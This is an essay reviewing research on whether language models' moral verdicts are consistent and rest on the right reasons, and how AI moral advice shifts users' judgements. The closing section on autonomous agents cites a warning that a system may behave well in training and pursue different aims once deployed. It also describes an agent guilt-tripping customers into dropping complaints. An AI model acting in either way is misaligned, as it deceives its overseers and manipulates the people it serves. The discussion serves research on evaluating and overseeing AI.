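Nokhiz and colleagues tested whether models apply a single moral theory consistently. They used deontology, which judges acts by rules, utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on well-being, and virtue ethics, which judges them by what a person of good character would do. They asked three small open models three questions about each scenario from the standpoint of each theory. Human annotators and a system based on Google's Gemini then translated the answers into logical statements. Two answers counted as a contradiction if, for example, one made a lie forbidden and the other made the same lie permissible.

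The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. The highest figure may come from only nine pairs, since three answers form three pairs, three models would give nine pairs per scenario, and seven out of nine is 78%. The questions in each set also involved slightly different moral tensions, which can justify different verdicts. The results show that small models can contradict themselves about a principle, but not how often larger ones do.

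### How consistent are people?

People have omission bias too. In *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated a classic 1991 experiment using 313 participants and again found a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action. Huang notes that the wording and order of questions also affect people's answers to surveys. Survey researchers have studied these effects for decades.

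Some of these patterns may reflect moral beliefs. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it, and someone with this view could reasonably choose inaction in both versions of a dilemma. She might also answer "no" to both questions about the deer because she thinks the decision belongs to her friend. People who would divert the trolley but not push the man may object to using a person to stop it. A model that gave the same answers might apply these principles, or it might have learned the pattern from human writing.

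A verdict that changes because the label "Case 1" has been replaced with "(A)" is much harder to defend, since no moral principle depends on a label. But memory can make people look more consistent than models on such tests. A person who answers both versions of a question may remember her first answer and make the second match it, while researchers usually give a model each version in a new conversation. Researchers could remove this advantage by giving each person only one version and comparing the groups' answers.

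Neither Lee and colleagues nor Huang tested people on all these variations, so the evidence that models are less consistent than people comes mainly from the four models that Cheung and colleagues tested, which are now several generations old. Newer models still have biases of the same kind, but these experiments don't show whether Opus 5, which has small biases at maximum reasoning, is less consistent than a person answering the same questions.

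## Do language models reach moral verdicts for the right reasons?

A language model could give acceptable moral verdicts for reasons that have nothing to do with morality, just as a judge could acquit an innocent man because she likes his tie. Such a judge may well convict the next innocent man. In a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs for whatever reason, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations.

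The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper, told his university's publication UAB Reporter (2026) that a system can perform well without understanding. He doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people disagree about whether the term "moral competence" applies to language models. If it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. A model could meet Haas and colleagues' less demanding definition by responding to the right facts in the right way, without caring about anyone. Researchers can look for this weaker competence by changing the facts of a case and seeing whether the verdict changes as it should.

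### Why competence is hard to test

Haas and colleagues name three main obstacles, including the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes this as the problem that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Famous moral questions are all over the internet, along with people's answers and arguments, so a model may answer one well from memory.

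Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations interact in a moral judgement. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party. The day on which you lie makes no difference, unless you have promised to tell the truth by Monday.

The problem of pluralism is that moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life. A better-designed question can't solve this, and the researchers suggest that it may take a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

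One proposal combines adversarial tests, which try to make a model fail, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. The adversarial questions should be new to the model and make it hard to guess which answer the questioner wants. Testers should also repeat each scenario in different words and formats, since these can change a model's verdict. Each question should contain details that testers can replace, some morally relevant and others not.

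### Changing one detail at a time

*Moral evaluations*, a set of lecture slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives a pair of cases that shows how such a test could work. A couple want a child, but the husband is infertile and doesn't know it. In one version, his father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with full disclosure and everyone's consent. A model that relied only on the fact that the child's biological father is also its grandfather might condemn both as incest.

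A competent judge would treat these cases very differently, but a model could do so for the wrong reason, because the cases differ in several ways. It might condemn a case because it involves sex, not because of the deception. A better test would start with the clinic case and change one detail at a time.

| Change to the clinic version | What a competent judge does |
|---|---|
| The appointment is on Tuesday instead of Monday | Gives the same verdict for the same reasons |
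| The wife and the father hide the donation from the husband | Judges it more harshly, because they are deceiving him |
| The father pressures the wife into agreeing | Judges it more harshly, because she hasn't freely consented |
| The wife hides a surprise party from her husband on the same day | Gives the same verdict, because this secret is harmless |

The last change catches a model that reacts to the word "hides" without considering what the wife is hiding.

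This test doesn't require everyone to agree about sperm donation. Someone who thinks the clinic version is already wrong can still be a competent judge, as long as she thinks secrecy makes it worse. Testers should ask for a rating and not just a yes or no, because she might answer "no" to every version.

Tests of moral reasoning also need to vary both relevant details, such as whether an act was secret, and irrelevant ones, such as whether it happened on a Tuesday. A model that condemned everything would pass every test with an irrelevant change. A model that answered yes or no at random would change its verdict half the time after any change (2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5), so it would appear sensitive to secrecy if researchers tested only relevant changes. A competent judge changes her verdict often when something relevant changes and rarely when something irrelevant does, while each of these models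 changes its verdict at the same rate in both cases.

### Finding the facts that matter

Few researchers have tested models in this way. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared these with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers. Only 33 asked for a justification, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. The survey doesn't cover work published after its searches ended in July 2025.

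Snoswell and colleagues mainly object that nearly all the scenarios had already been reduced to little more than the details that matter, typically in a few sentences. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. Someone asking a friend for advice, by contrast, may talk for ten minutes about work, the weather and her sister before mentioning what matters.

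Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether this packaging makes models look better than they are. They divided moral judgement into five tasks: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion and recognising missing information. Six models and a group of ordinary people did all five tasks on 12 scenarios from published research. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task.

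In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 new scenarios from an unpublished collection. They had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language so that the wording didn't distinguish the important facts from irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers.

The researchers gave each model a score, β, relative to the ordinary people, whose score was 0. A score can be converted into the chance that a rater would prefer the model's answer:

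P(rater prefers the model) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features in the first experiment, which converts to 58%. The table shows the same conversion for the other significant results on this task.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference from people |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
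| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

No model did significantly worse than people on any task in the first experiment. In the second, three models did worse at finding the relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighing them. The models gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did, which suggests that their main difficulty was finding the relevant features.

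The cause of the reversal is less clear, because two things changed between the experiments. The first set of scenarios picked out the important facts and may have been in the models' training data, while the second set was new and didn't pick out the facts. The models might have done worse because they had to find the relevant facts or because they couldn't rely on memory. Testing them on new scenarios that pick out the important facts would separate these explanations. All six models also date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about today's best models.

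### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) grades a model's reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made to show she cares. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the 23,018 grading criteria, each weighted from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful.

A response earns credit for meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the negative ones. For the unappealing meal, suppose the criteria are considering the friend's feelings (+3), suggesting a tactful reply (+2) and recommending an insult (−3). A response that considers her feelings, suggests no reply and avoids the insult gets

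(3 + 3) / (3 + 2 + 3) = 75%

Another language model does the marking. It scored about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human experts.

The researchers graded the chains of thought of 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas. On average, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations logically. Scores barely correlated with results in mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Some small models beat larger ones from the same family, perhaps because they wrote out more of their reasoning.

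The 47.9% may be a less serious weakness than it looks, because good human reasoning doesn't get full marks either. Experts who wrote high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas scored 0.53 on average, where 1 is perfect. A second group of experts argued for the opposite conclusions and scored 0.55, which is evidence that the marking scheme doesn't favour one verdict over another. These scores also mean that a model can miss many of the criteria without reasoning badly.

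Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* greatly underestimates the models. They had models write marking schemes for the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done. Schemes by three leading models covered 83.6–89.0% of what the philosophers' schemes contained, while the same models' ordinary answers to the dilemmas scored 68–72%. The models could evidently identify many considerations that they left out of their ordinary answers.

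However, this test barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Mistral 7B, a small, old model, covered 85.7%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have most of the relevant moral knowledge. But a long list of sensible considerations may also match most of any philosopher's list even if the model that wrote it doesn't understand the case.

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke *MoReBench*'s rule that a criterion should fit most good answers. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria in more general terms, with a second model checking the changes. The average score then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of this increase was expected, since general criteria are easier to satisfy than specific ones. But the rule is *MoReBench*'s own, so the original low scores are poor evidence that models reason badly.

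Neither side has shown whether the models' verdicts depend on the considerations the models mention. A student can list every argument for and against a policy and then adopt her teacher's position. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

### High principles in every answer

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) claim in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that models have learned to sound morally mature without being so, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. Other language models then assigned each of more than 600 answers to one of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development.

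At stages 1 and 2 of Kohlberg's model of moral development, people reason about punishment and self-interest. At stages 3 and 4 they appeal to social expectations and rules, and at stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles such as universal rights. Kasat and colleagues put about half of human reasoning at stage 4 and a fifth at stages 5 and 6. They put 10% of the models' reasoning at stage 4 and 86% at stages 5 and 6.

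The models also seemed unusually uniform across dilemmas. Their average stage varied only from 5.28 on a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 on the trolley problem, whereas people tend to reason at different stages about different problems. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. In most models, the stage of the justification matched the stage of the choice. But some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that the researchers classed as stage 3 or 4.

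The mismatch between the models' choices and their stated reasons is the most interesting result, because it suggests that the reasons didn't produce the choices. But finding a mismatch requires assigning each choice to one of Kohlberg's stages, which describe reasons. Heinz might refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison, because he respects the law, or because another patient has an equal right to it. These reasons belong to different stages, though they lead to the same choice. A model that appeals to principle to defend obeying the law therefore isn't necessarily contradicting itself.

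The uniformity is weaker evidence than Kasat and colleagues suggest. They say a system isn't reasoning about different problems if it gives them identical outputs. But answers at the same stage needn't be identical. A person might defend Heinz because life matters more than property, and condemn a broken promise because it treats someone as a mere tool. Both reasons appeal to principle but otherwise have little in common. Nearly every answer is also at one of the top two stages, which leaves little room for variation.

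The comparison with ordinary adults has a similar problem. A moral philosopher would probably reach stage 5 or 6 on all six dilemmas, and that wouldn't prove she was only imitating moral reasoning. Models may use the language of principle because their training data included a lot of philosophy, or because human raters rewarded it during training. Either could be true whether or not the principles affect their verdicts. The experiment does give a good reason not to be impressed by high-minded language, since even Ministral 8B, the smallest model tested, averaged stage 5.17.

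### Moral concepts inside the model

Researchers can also look for moral considerations in a model's internal activity. Two recent studies start from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into categories such as care/harm, fairness/cheating, and loyalty/betrayal.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect each of six moral concerns in the internal vectors of open models. Each classifier identifies a direction, a pattern of numbers that becomes stronger when the text involves that concern. The six directions overlapped but remained distinct, so the models represented more than whether a text was morally loaded. When two concerns conflicted in a dilemma, the dilemma's direction partly combined the directions for those concerns. The match was 2.7 times as strong as for mismatched pairs, but most of what distinguished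 a dilemma was specific to the conflict.

This is some evidence that models represent moral problems in terms of their parts. But a classifier can find information that the model may not use, as with the carries in Olmo. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses causal interventions to test whether such representations affect a model's moral judgements.

This kind of intervention could be combined with the sperm donation test. If a model condemns the secret donation because of the deception, weakening its representation of deception should make it judge that version less harshly. The change should have much less effect on its verdict about the version in which the father pressures the wife. If both verdicts changed equally, the model would probably be relying on a less specific representation of wrongdoing. The expected result would show only that the model used the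 right consideration in these cases. The model might still miss a deception described less plainly.

### When people prefer the model's explanation

Several studies have found that people rate moral explanations by language models above those by people. Aharoni and colleagues found this in 2024 using a modified Turing test, and their participants also considered the model's moral evaluations more trustworthy. In 2025, Dillion and colleagues compared a model with the professional ethicist who writes *The Ethicist*, a column in The New York Times. May summarises such findings by saying that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to the column's. Kasat and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Garcia and colleagues, in which people preferred the models' moral judgements and were only slightly better than chance at identifying them.

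These results show that models perform well at writing persuasive moral explanations, which may reasonably matter to someone who wants help putting her thoughts into words. They don't establish competence, because a rater sees only the finished text. A model could reach its verdict for one reason and then defend it well with another, just as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment gave plausible but mistaken reasons for choosing their stockings.

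Training also makes the ratings less informative. Developers commonly train models to produce answers that human raters like, so a model can get high ratings from other people without having become a better moral judge. Fluent, well-organised writing may also raise ratings regardless of the quality of the moral reasoning. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced their raters.

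Their second experiment gives another reason for doubt. Raters didn't significantly prefer the professional philosophers' answers to ordinary people's on any of the five tasks. The researchers had picked the best of several answers from each group, which may have narrowed the gap. Philosophers may also be no better at everyday moral problems, or they may be better and the raters couldn't tell. If the raters couldn't tell, their preference for a model over a professional ethicist doesn't show that the model has moral expertise.

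A more informative study would test whether a model's explanation predicts its other verdicts. If a model says the donation is wrong because the husband doesn't know about it, researchers can start a new conversation in which he does know. If the model condemns the donation just as strongly but now gives a different reason, it probably wasn't relying on the secrecy. One such result is weak evidence, because an act can be wrong for two reasons, but the same result across many cases would be good evidence that the model's explanations don't match the real grounds for its verdicts. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed investigated whether a model's justifications were the real basis of its verdicts.

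## Must a system reason like a person before its moral judgement is relied on?

Researchers can't yet show that a language model's moral verdicts depend on the considerations it mentions, but people ask for those verdicts anyway. They also rely on many things that don't reason as they do. A smoke alarm has no idea what a fire is, and nobody minds as long as it goes off when there is smoke. Four views about whether moral judgement is different are worth considering:

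- A good record is enough.
- The system must respond to the right reasons.
- The system must extend moral concepts to new cases as people would on reflection.
- Resembling people is the wrong aim, because human moral judgement has serious faults.

### Judging a system by its record

On the simplest view, a model's moral judgement can be relied on if thoughtful people have approved of nearly all its advice on thousands of moral problems, however it reached that advice. A comparison by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, supports this view. Image classifiers make some mistakes no person would make, so they evidently don't sort pictures quite as people do, but they can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike their training data. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems with inhuman motives might be reliable in the same way,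 though he accepts that such motives make their behaviour in new cases harder to predict.

A record has to be very long to rule out rare mistakes. A model that makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases still has a fair chance of getting through 300 cases without one:

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

If a million people then asked the system for advice, about 10,000 of them would get a seriously mistaken answer. A longer record would help only if future cases resemble past ones. For example, GPT-4's excellent record in ordinary addition was a poor guide to how well it would add in base 9.

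A system's record of moral judgement is harder to check than a thermometer's accuracy, which we can test in boiling water, because we can compare moral verdicts only with other moral verdicts. This comparison works well where nearly everyone agrees, but people least need advice in those cases.

### Responding to the right reasons

Suppose a model always tells people to keep their friends' secrets, and its record is perfect because every secret so far has been harmless. Then a user writes that his friend has confided a plan to poison a neighbour's dog. A model that had been considering the harm would now give different advice, while one that had only reacted to the word "secret" would not. Their records up to that point would be identical, which is a good argument for caring about a model's reasons as well as its verdicts.

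Someone who trusts records could fairly reply that a test of a model's reasons is just another record, since researchers can only ever observe a limited number of verdicts. But researchers could learn more from twenty well-chosen cases like the one about the dog than from a thousand about harmless secrets.

A model could pass such tests without reasoning like a person in every way. It would have to take account of harm, consent and deception, but its internal operations could be quite unlike ours. This difference would not matter if its verdicts changed whenever someone was deceived, and changed because of the deception. However, a model with different operations might disagree with people about what counts as deception in a case that nobody has met before.

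### Extending concepts to new cases

Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that AI systems will have to make many decisions of this kind. He starts with how philosophers work. They might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then look for a case that doesn't seem to fit. For example, a woman looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time is true and she has a good reason for it, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge. Philosophers can change the definition or give up the intuition, and they go back and forth until their principles and their judgements about cases fit together, a result they call reflective equilibrium.

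Carlsmith compares applying a concept in unfamiliar cases with out-of-distribution generalisation. The concept's familiar uses are like training data, and philosophy helps people decide how to apply it elsewhere.

There may be no objectively correct way to extend moral values to new cases. Carlsmith's example is whether to use pigs in medical experiments. People with the same values could extend them to pigs in different ways, and perhaps no fact settles who is right. They may still want the decision made by their own method, even if they can't say exactly what it is. If so, a system could excel at mathematics and science and still extend a concept such as cruelty in a way no person would accept. Carlsmith thinks that teaching it ethics may therefore be more like bringing it up in a particular culture.

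His main example is manipulation. People care a great deal about whether others manipulate them, but they have only a rough idea of what manipulation is. Brainwashing obviously counts, while an emotional speech may or may not. The question would come up constantly for a very capable AI system, because it could predict and control people's reactions far better than any advertiser can. It couldn't always ask people what they counted as manipulation, because the situation might be too complicated for them to understand or there might be no time. Even asking could be manipulative. If the system could predict that people would approve of its plan under one description and reject it under another, its choice of description would control their answer.

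Carlsmith expects advanced systems to be able to do philosophy as people would, since they would know a lot about how people think. He thinks it is harder to make sure they actually do it that way.

Carlsmith also limits his claim. A system's idea of honesty could differ a little from ours, as two people's ideas do, and still lead to honest behaviour in every case that comes up. A system doesn't need subtle philosophy to classify killing everyone or lying about its motives as unacceptable. Society also survives many philosophical mistakes. For example, people often disagree about whether a remark was dishonest, so some of them must be wrong. Carlsmith worries most about mistakes that send civilisation permanently in the wrong direction.

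With these limits, the argument is fairly strong. It supports requiring human-like judgement mainly where a case is unfamiliar, the stakes are high and no person can check the answer. It is less clear whose judgement the system should resemble. Carlsmith accepts that people might extend the same values differently even after reflection. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that developers would have to either impose one philosophical tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce them all, and found neither acceptable.

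The same reader asked what would happen if AI systems became better than people at most things but lagged behind in philosophy. By then it might be too late to stop. The reader later added that the systems might call for a pause themselves if they realised how bad they were at philosophy and what this meant, but expected that they wouldn't realise it. Such a lag is plausible because a program can check millions of mathematical answers during training, but no program can do the same for ethics. The weak link between moral and mathematical scores in *MoReBench* is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that models are worse than people at ethics.

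A related argument is that greater intelligence might improve a system's beliefs without improving its values. A system can correct false beliefs when its predictions fail, and it can drop concepts that no longer help it predict. But its values still have to be about people, even if it could predict events perfectly well without the concept of a person, and it cannot learn by experiment who should count as one. If so, developers would have to work directly on value generalisation, which means applying values sensibly in situations nobody has met before. They could begin by teaching a system to notice when a case is unfamiliar, so that it can stop and ask for help.

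GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar games doesn't refute this argument, because a game shows the player whether a move worked. In a moral case, a person who feels wronged may complain, but someone still has to judge whether the complaint is fair. The argument is weaker if it assumes that ordinary training can't teach value generalisation at all. Models are trained on many examples of how people apply words such as "cruel" and "unfair", and tests on familiar dilemmas can't show how much this would help them in a case that is new to everyone.

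### Is human judgement a good standard?

People have moral biases, including omission bias, and most people in some past societies saw nothing wrong with slavery. Dale and Saad (2024) argue in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, AI systems that followed human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

Evolutionary debunking arguments use the origin of a value as a reason to doubt it. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In these arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were morally correct, so we have no good reason to trust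 them. Some philosophers use such arguments only against particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Others use them against morality as a whole.

Dale and Saad describe these arguments as extremely controversial. Some critics object that the same reasoning would undermine too many of our other beliefs. Also, if evolution has discredited all our values, as the broadest version claims, we have none left with which to choose better ones. The narrower versions avoid this problem, but an AI system could take them too far. It might decide that people favour humans over animals because of tribal instincts, and then reject special concern for friends and family on the same grounds.

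Dale and Saad conclude that when an AI system meets an argument for changing its values, it should risk changing them too little rather than too much. Handling one such argument badly could make a safe system dangerous, but getting one right won't fix a system that is already dangerous. They also want people to be able to correct the system's mistakes. So even someone who thinks human values are badly flawed has a reason to prefer a system that starts close to those values and changes slowly.

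This view conflicts with Carlsmith's less than it seems, because reflection can remove some human faults. He mentions a person who thinks eating meat is acceptable and later decides it is wrong. The two views conflict only if careful people would keep a prejudice however long they reflected. If a system then disagreed with all of them, it might have made a moral discovery or a mistake, and we could tell which only if it gave an argument we could follow and assess.

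### Taking a verdict on trust

Even if a model's moral verdicts were better than ours, we would have a reason not to simply adopt them. Suppose a woman stops eating meat only because of a model's verdict that it is wrong, and the verdict is correct. She has a true moral belief but doesn't understand why it is true, so she can't explain her decision to her children or tell whether the same reason applies to eggs or leather.

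This is a good objection to relying on a model for everything, but people sometimes have good reason to defer. A manager who has to decide whether to dismiss her own brother knows that her judgement may be biased, and she should probably trust someone else's. If a mistake would harm other people, making the right decision may matter more than her understanding of it. She may also understand it later if the adviser explains the reasons.

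*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) asks when people should defer to AI systems that are more accurate than human experts. It defends a total evidence account, in which a person weighs the system's verdict together with everything else they know. The paper contrasts this with preemptionism, the view that the verdict should replace the person's own reasons. The total evidence account seems better for moral questions. A manager seeking a model's advice, for example, knows things about her brother and her staff that she may not think to tell it, and weighing the advice against them requires her to keep thinking about the reasons.

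Someone also has to answer for the decision. If a doctor follows a model's advice and the patient suffers, the patient can demand an explanation or compensation from the doctor, and the hospital can discipline her. A model can produce an apology, but it has nothing to lose. A doctor who followed the advice without understanding it can say only that the model is usually right. That might justify relying on a blood test, which leaves the choice of treatment to her, but it is a poor defence of a moral choice, because the patient is entitled to know why she thought it was right. Whoever answers for a decision therefore needs reasons they can personally defend, even if the model reached the same verdict in another way.

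### How advice changes users' judgements

It is hard for people to weigh advice against their own view if the advice changes that view without their noticing. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers contained arguments for the sacrifice and others contained arguments against it. Each participant read one of these answers and then either the trolley problem or the footbridge version.

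People tended to agree with whichever advice they had read, and in the footbridge dilemma the advice reversed the majority's verdict. It made little difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but the verdicts people thought they would have given still differed according to the advice they had read.

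The effect on ordinary users may be smaller. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. Advice probably has less influence on people who skim it. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it couldn't show whether both kinds of advice had an effect or only one did.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, compared moral verdicts made with and without ChatGPT's advice in Japan. Without advice, 50.5% of people approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% approved of pushing the man. Advice changed verdicts about diverting the trolley but had no significant effect on verdicts about pushing the man. Ikeda suggests that decisions based on negative emotions are harder to influence. The comparison is imperfect because the people without advice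 came from an earlier survey of only 111, but it is a reason to doubt that advice can shift every moral judgement.

Later experiments used conversations instead of a single answer. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one from overall well-being. Each of 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one version. The researchers estimated people's leanings towards rules and well-being separately, so one could rise without the other falling. Each version strengthened the leaning that matched its principles and left the other about the same.

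Two weeks later, the differences between the groups were smaller but still there. The gap in leaning towards rules had fallen from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations, and the gap in leaning towards well-being from 0.98 to 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this slight decay, which seems to understate the drop in the first gap. People judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. But memory can't easily explain why, in a second experiment, the changes carried over to people's opinions of public policies.

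Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young people rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, while another chatbot discussed other acts without trying to change anyone's mind. These are the average ratings for the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions:

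| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Neutral chatbot | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Some of this change might have happened anyway, because extreme ratings often move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this, since the average rating there started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled this explanation out with further analyses. They also infer that people didn't notice the persuasion, because people found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That inference is weak, since people can recognise an attempt to persuade them and still like whoever is making it.

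Together, the four studies are good evidence that a model's advice can change moral judgements, at least for a few weeks. An inconsistent model may therefore push users in different directions for no good reason. A consistent one avoids this but could push millions of people in the same direction, which would be worse if its principles were wrong.

### Advice to one person

Dale and Saad point out that the right values for an AI system may depend on its use. It may be fine for an assistant to follow its user's preferences if it can affect only her, but a system that could shape humanity's future shouldn't depend on one person's wishes. The evidence we need before relying on a system should also depend on its use.

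A woman might ask a model whether to tell a friend that his wife is having an affair. She makes the final decision and can ignore a strange answer, so a good record on ordinary, messy questions may be enough for her to rely on the model. Anyone who also cares about the model's reasons would want to know whether its advice would change if the friend had once asked her to tell him such things. The model's ability to extend moral concepts to a world transformed by AI hardly matters here.

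Users usually tell a story from their own side, and this matters. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. The models' verdicts held up fairly well under superficial edits but often changed when the point of view changed. The woman could therefore start a new conversation and describe the affair from the wife's side. Krügel and colleagues recommend asking a chatbot for alternative arguments. She should also write down her own view before she asks, because she may not be able to tell afterwards how much the advice changed it.

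### Ranking patients for transplants

A hospital with one liver and two patients has to make a medical prediction and a moral choice. Suppose it scores each patient from 0 to 1 for urgency and for expected benefit, and combines the scores:

Priority = w × urgency + (1 − w) × benefit

Ana will die soon without the liver but would gain only a few years from it, so she scores 1 for urgency and 0.3 for benefit. Ben can wait but would gain many years, so he scores 0.2 for urgency and 1 for benefit. If urgency has a weight of 0.4 and benefit 0.6, Ben comes first, by 0.68 to 0.58. If the weights are swapped, Ana comes first, by 0.72 to 0.52.

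Hospitals find out how long their patients live, so a good record can show that a model predicts survival accurately, but not which value of w is right. A model trained to agree with doctors' past decisions would learn some balance between urgency and benefit that no one had chosen, along with any prejudice in those decisions. In practice, the argument that human judgement is a poor standard is strongest here.

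The safest arrangement is for people to choose w in public and for the model only to make predictions. Researchers should also check that rankings change with a patient's urgency but not with her name or occupation. A committee should decide cases the rule wasn't designed for, such as when a new machine could keep Ana alive for months. A doctor should be able to explain every ranking to the patients, who should be able to appeal.

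### An agent that acts without review

An AI agent that handles a company's complaints might make 5,000 decisions a day. If it made a serious moral mistake once in 10,000 decisions, it would make one every two days, and these mistakes might go unnoticed. It would also meet unfamiliar cases, some written by people trying to trick it. A good record is weakest as evidence here, especially if the agent earned it under supervision. Dale and Saad warn that a system may behave well in training and pursue different aims once it is in use. Researchers would therefore need to use causal interventions as well as questions to examine the agent's reasons.

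Carlsmith's problem of manipulation could arise on a small scale. Suppose the agent learns that customers often drop their complaints when it mentions how upset the staff are. The remark might be honest information or a way of making customers feel guilty, and the agent would have to decide which without asking anyone. So it matters a good deal whether the agent applies the concept of manipulation to new cases as people would.

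Dale and Saad suggest training AI systems to seek a person's approval before any high-stakes action. They also propose a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. If one member accepted a bad argument, the others could block the action. The parliament would help less if its members had similar training and made the same mistakes. The design also assumes that doing nothing is usually safe, and Dale and Saad accept that this is false in combat or on a motorway.

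Asking for approval has a weakness too, because the agent first has to recognise that the stakes are high, which is partly a moral judgement. The company can reduce the problem by listing the decisions that always need a person's approval, such as closing the account of a customer who says she is ill, and by letting the agent decide alone only where someone could later reverse the decision.
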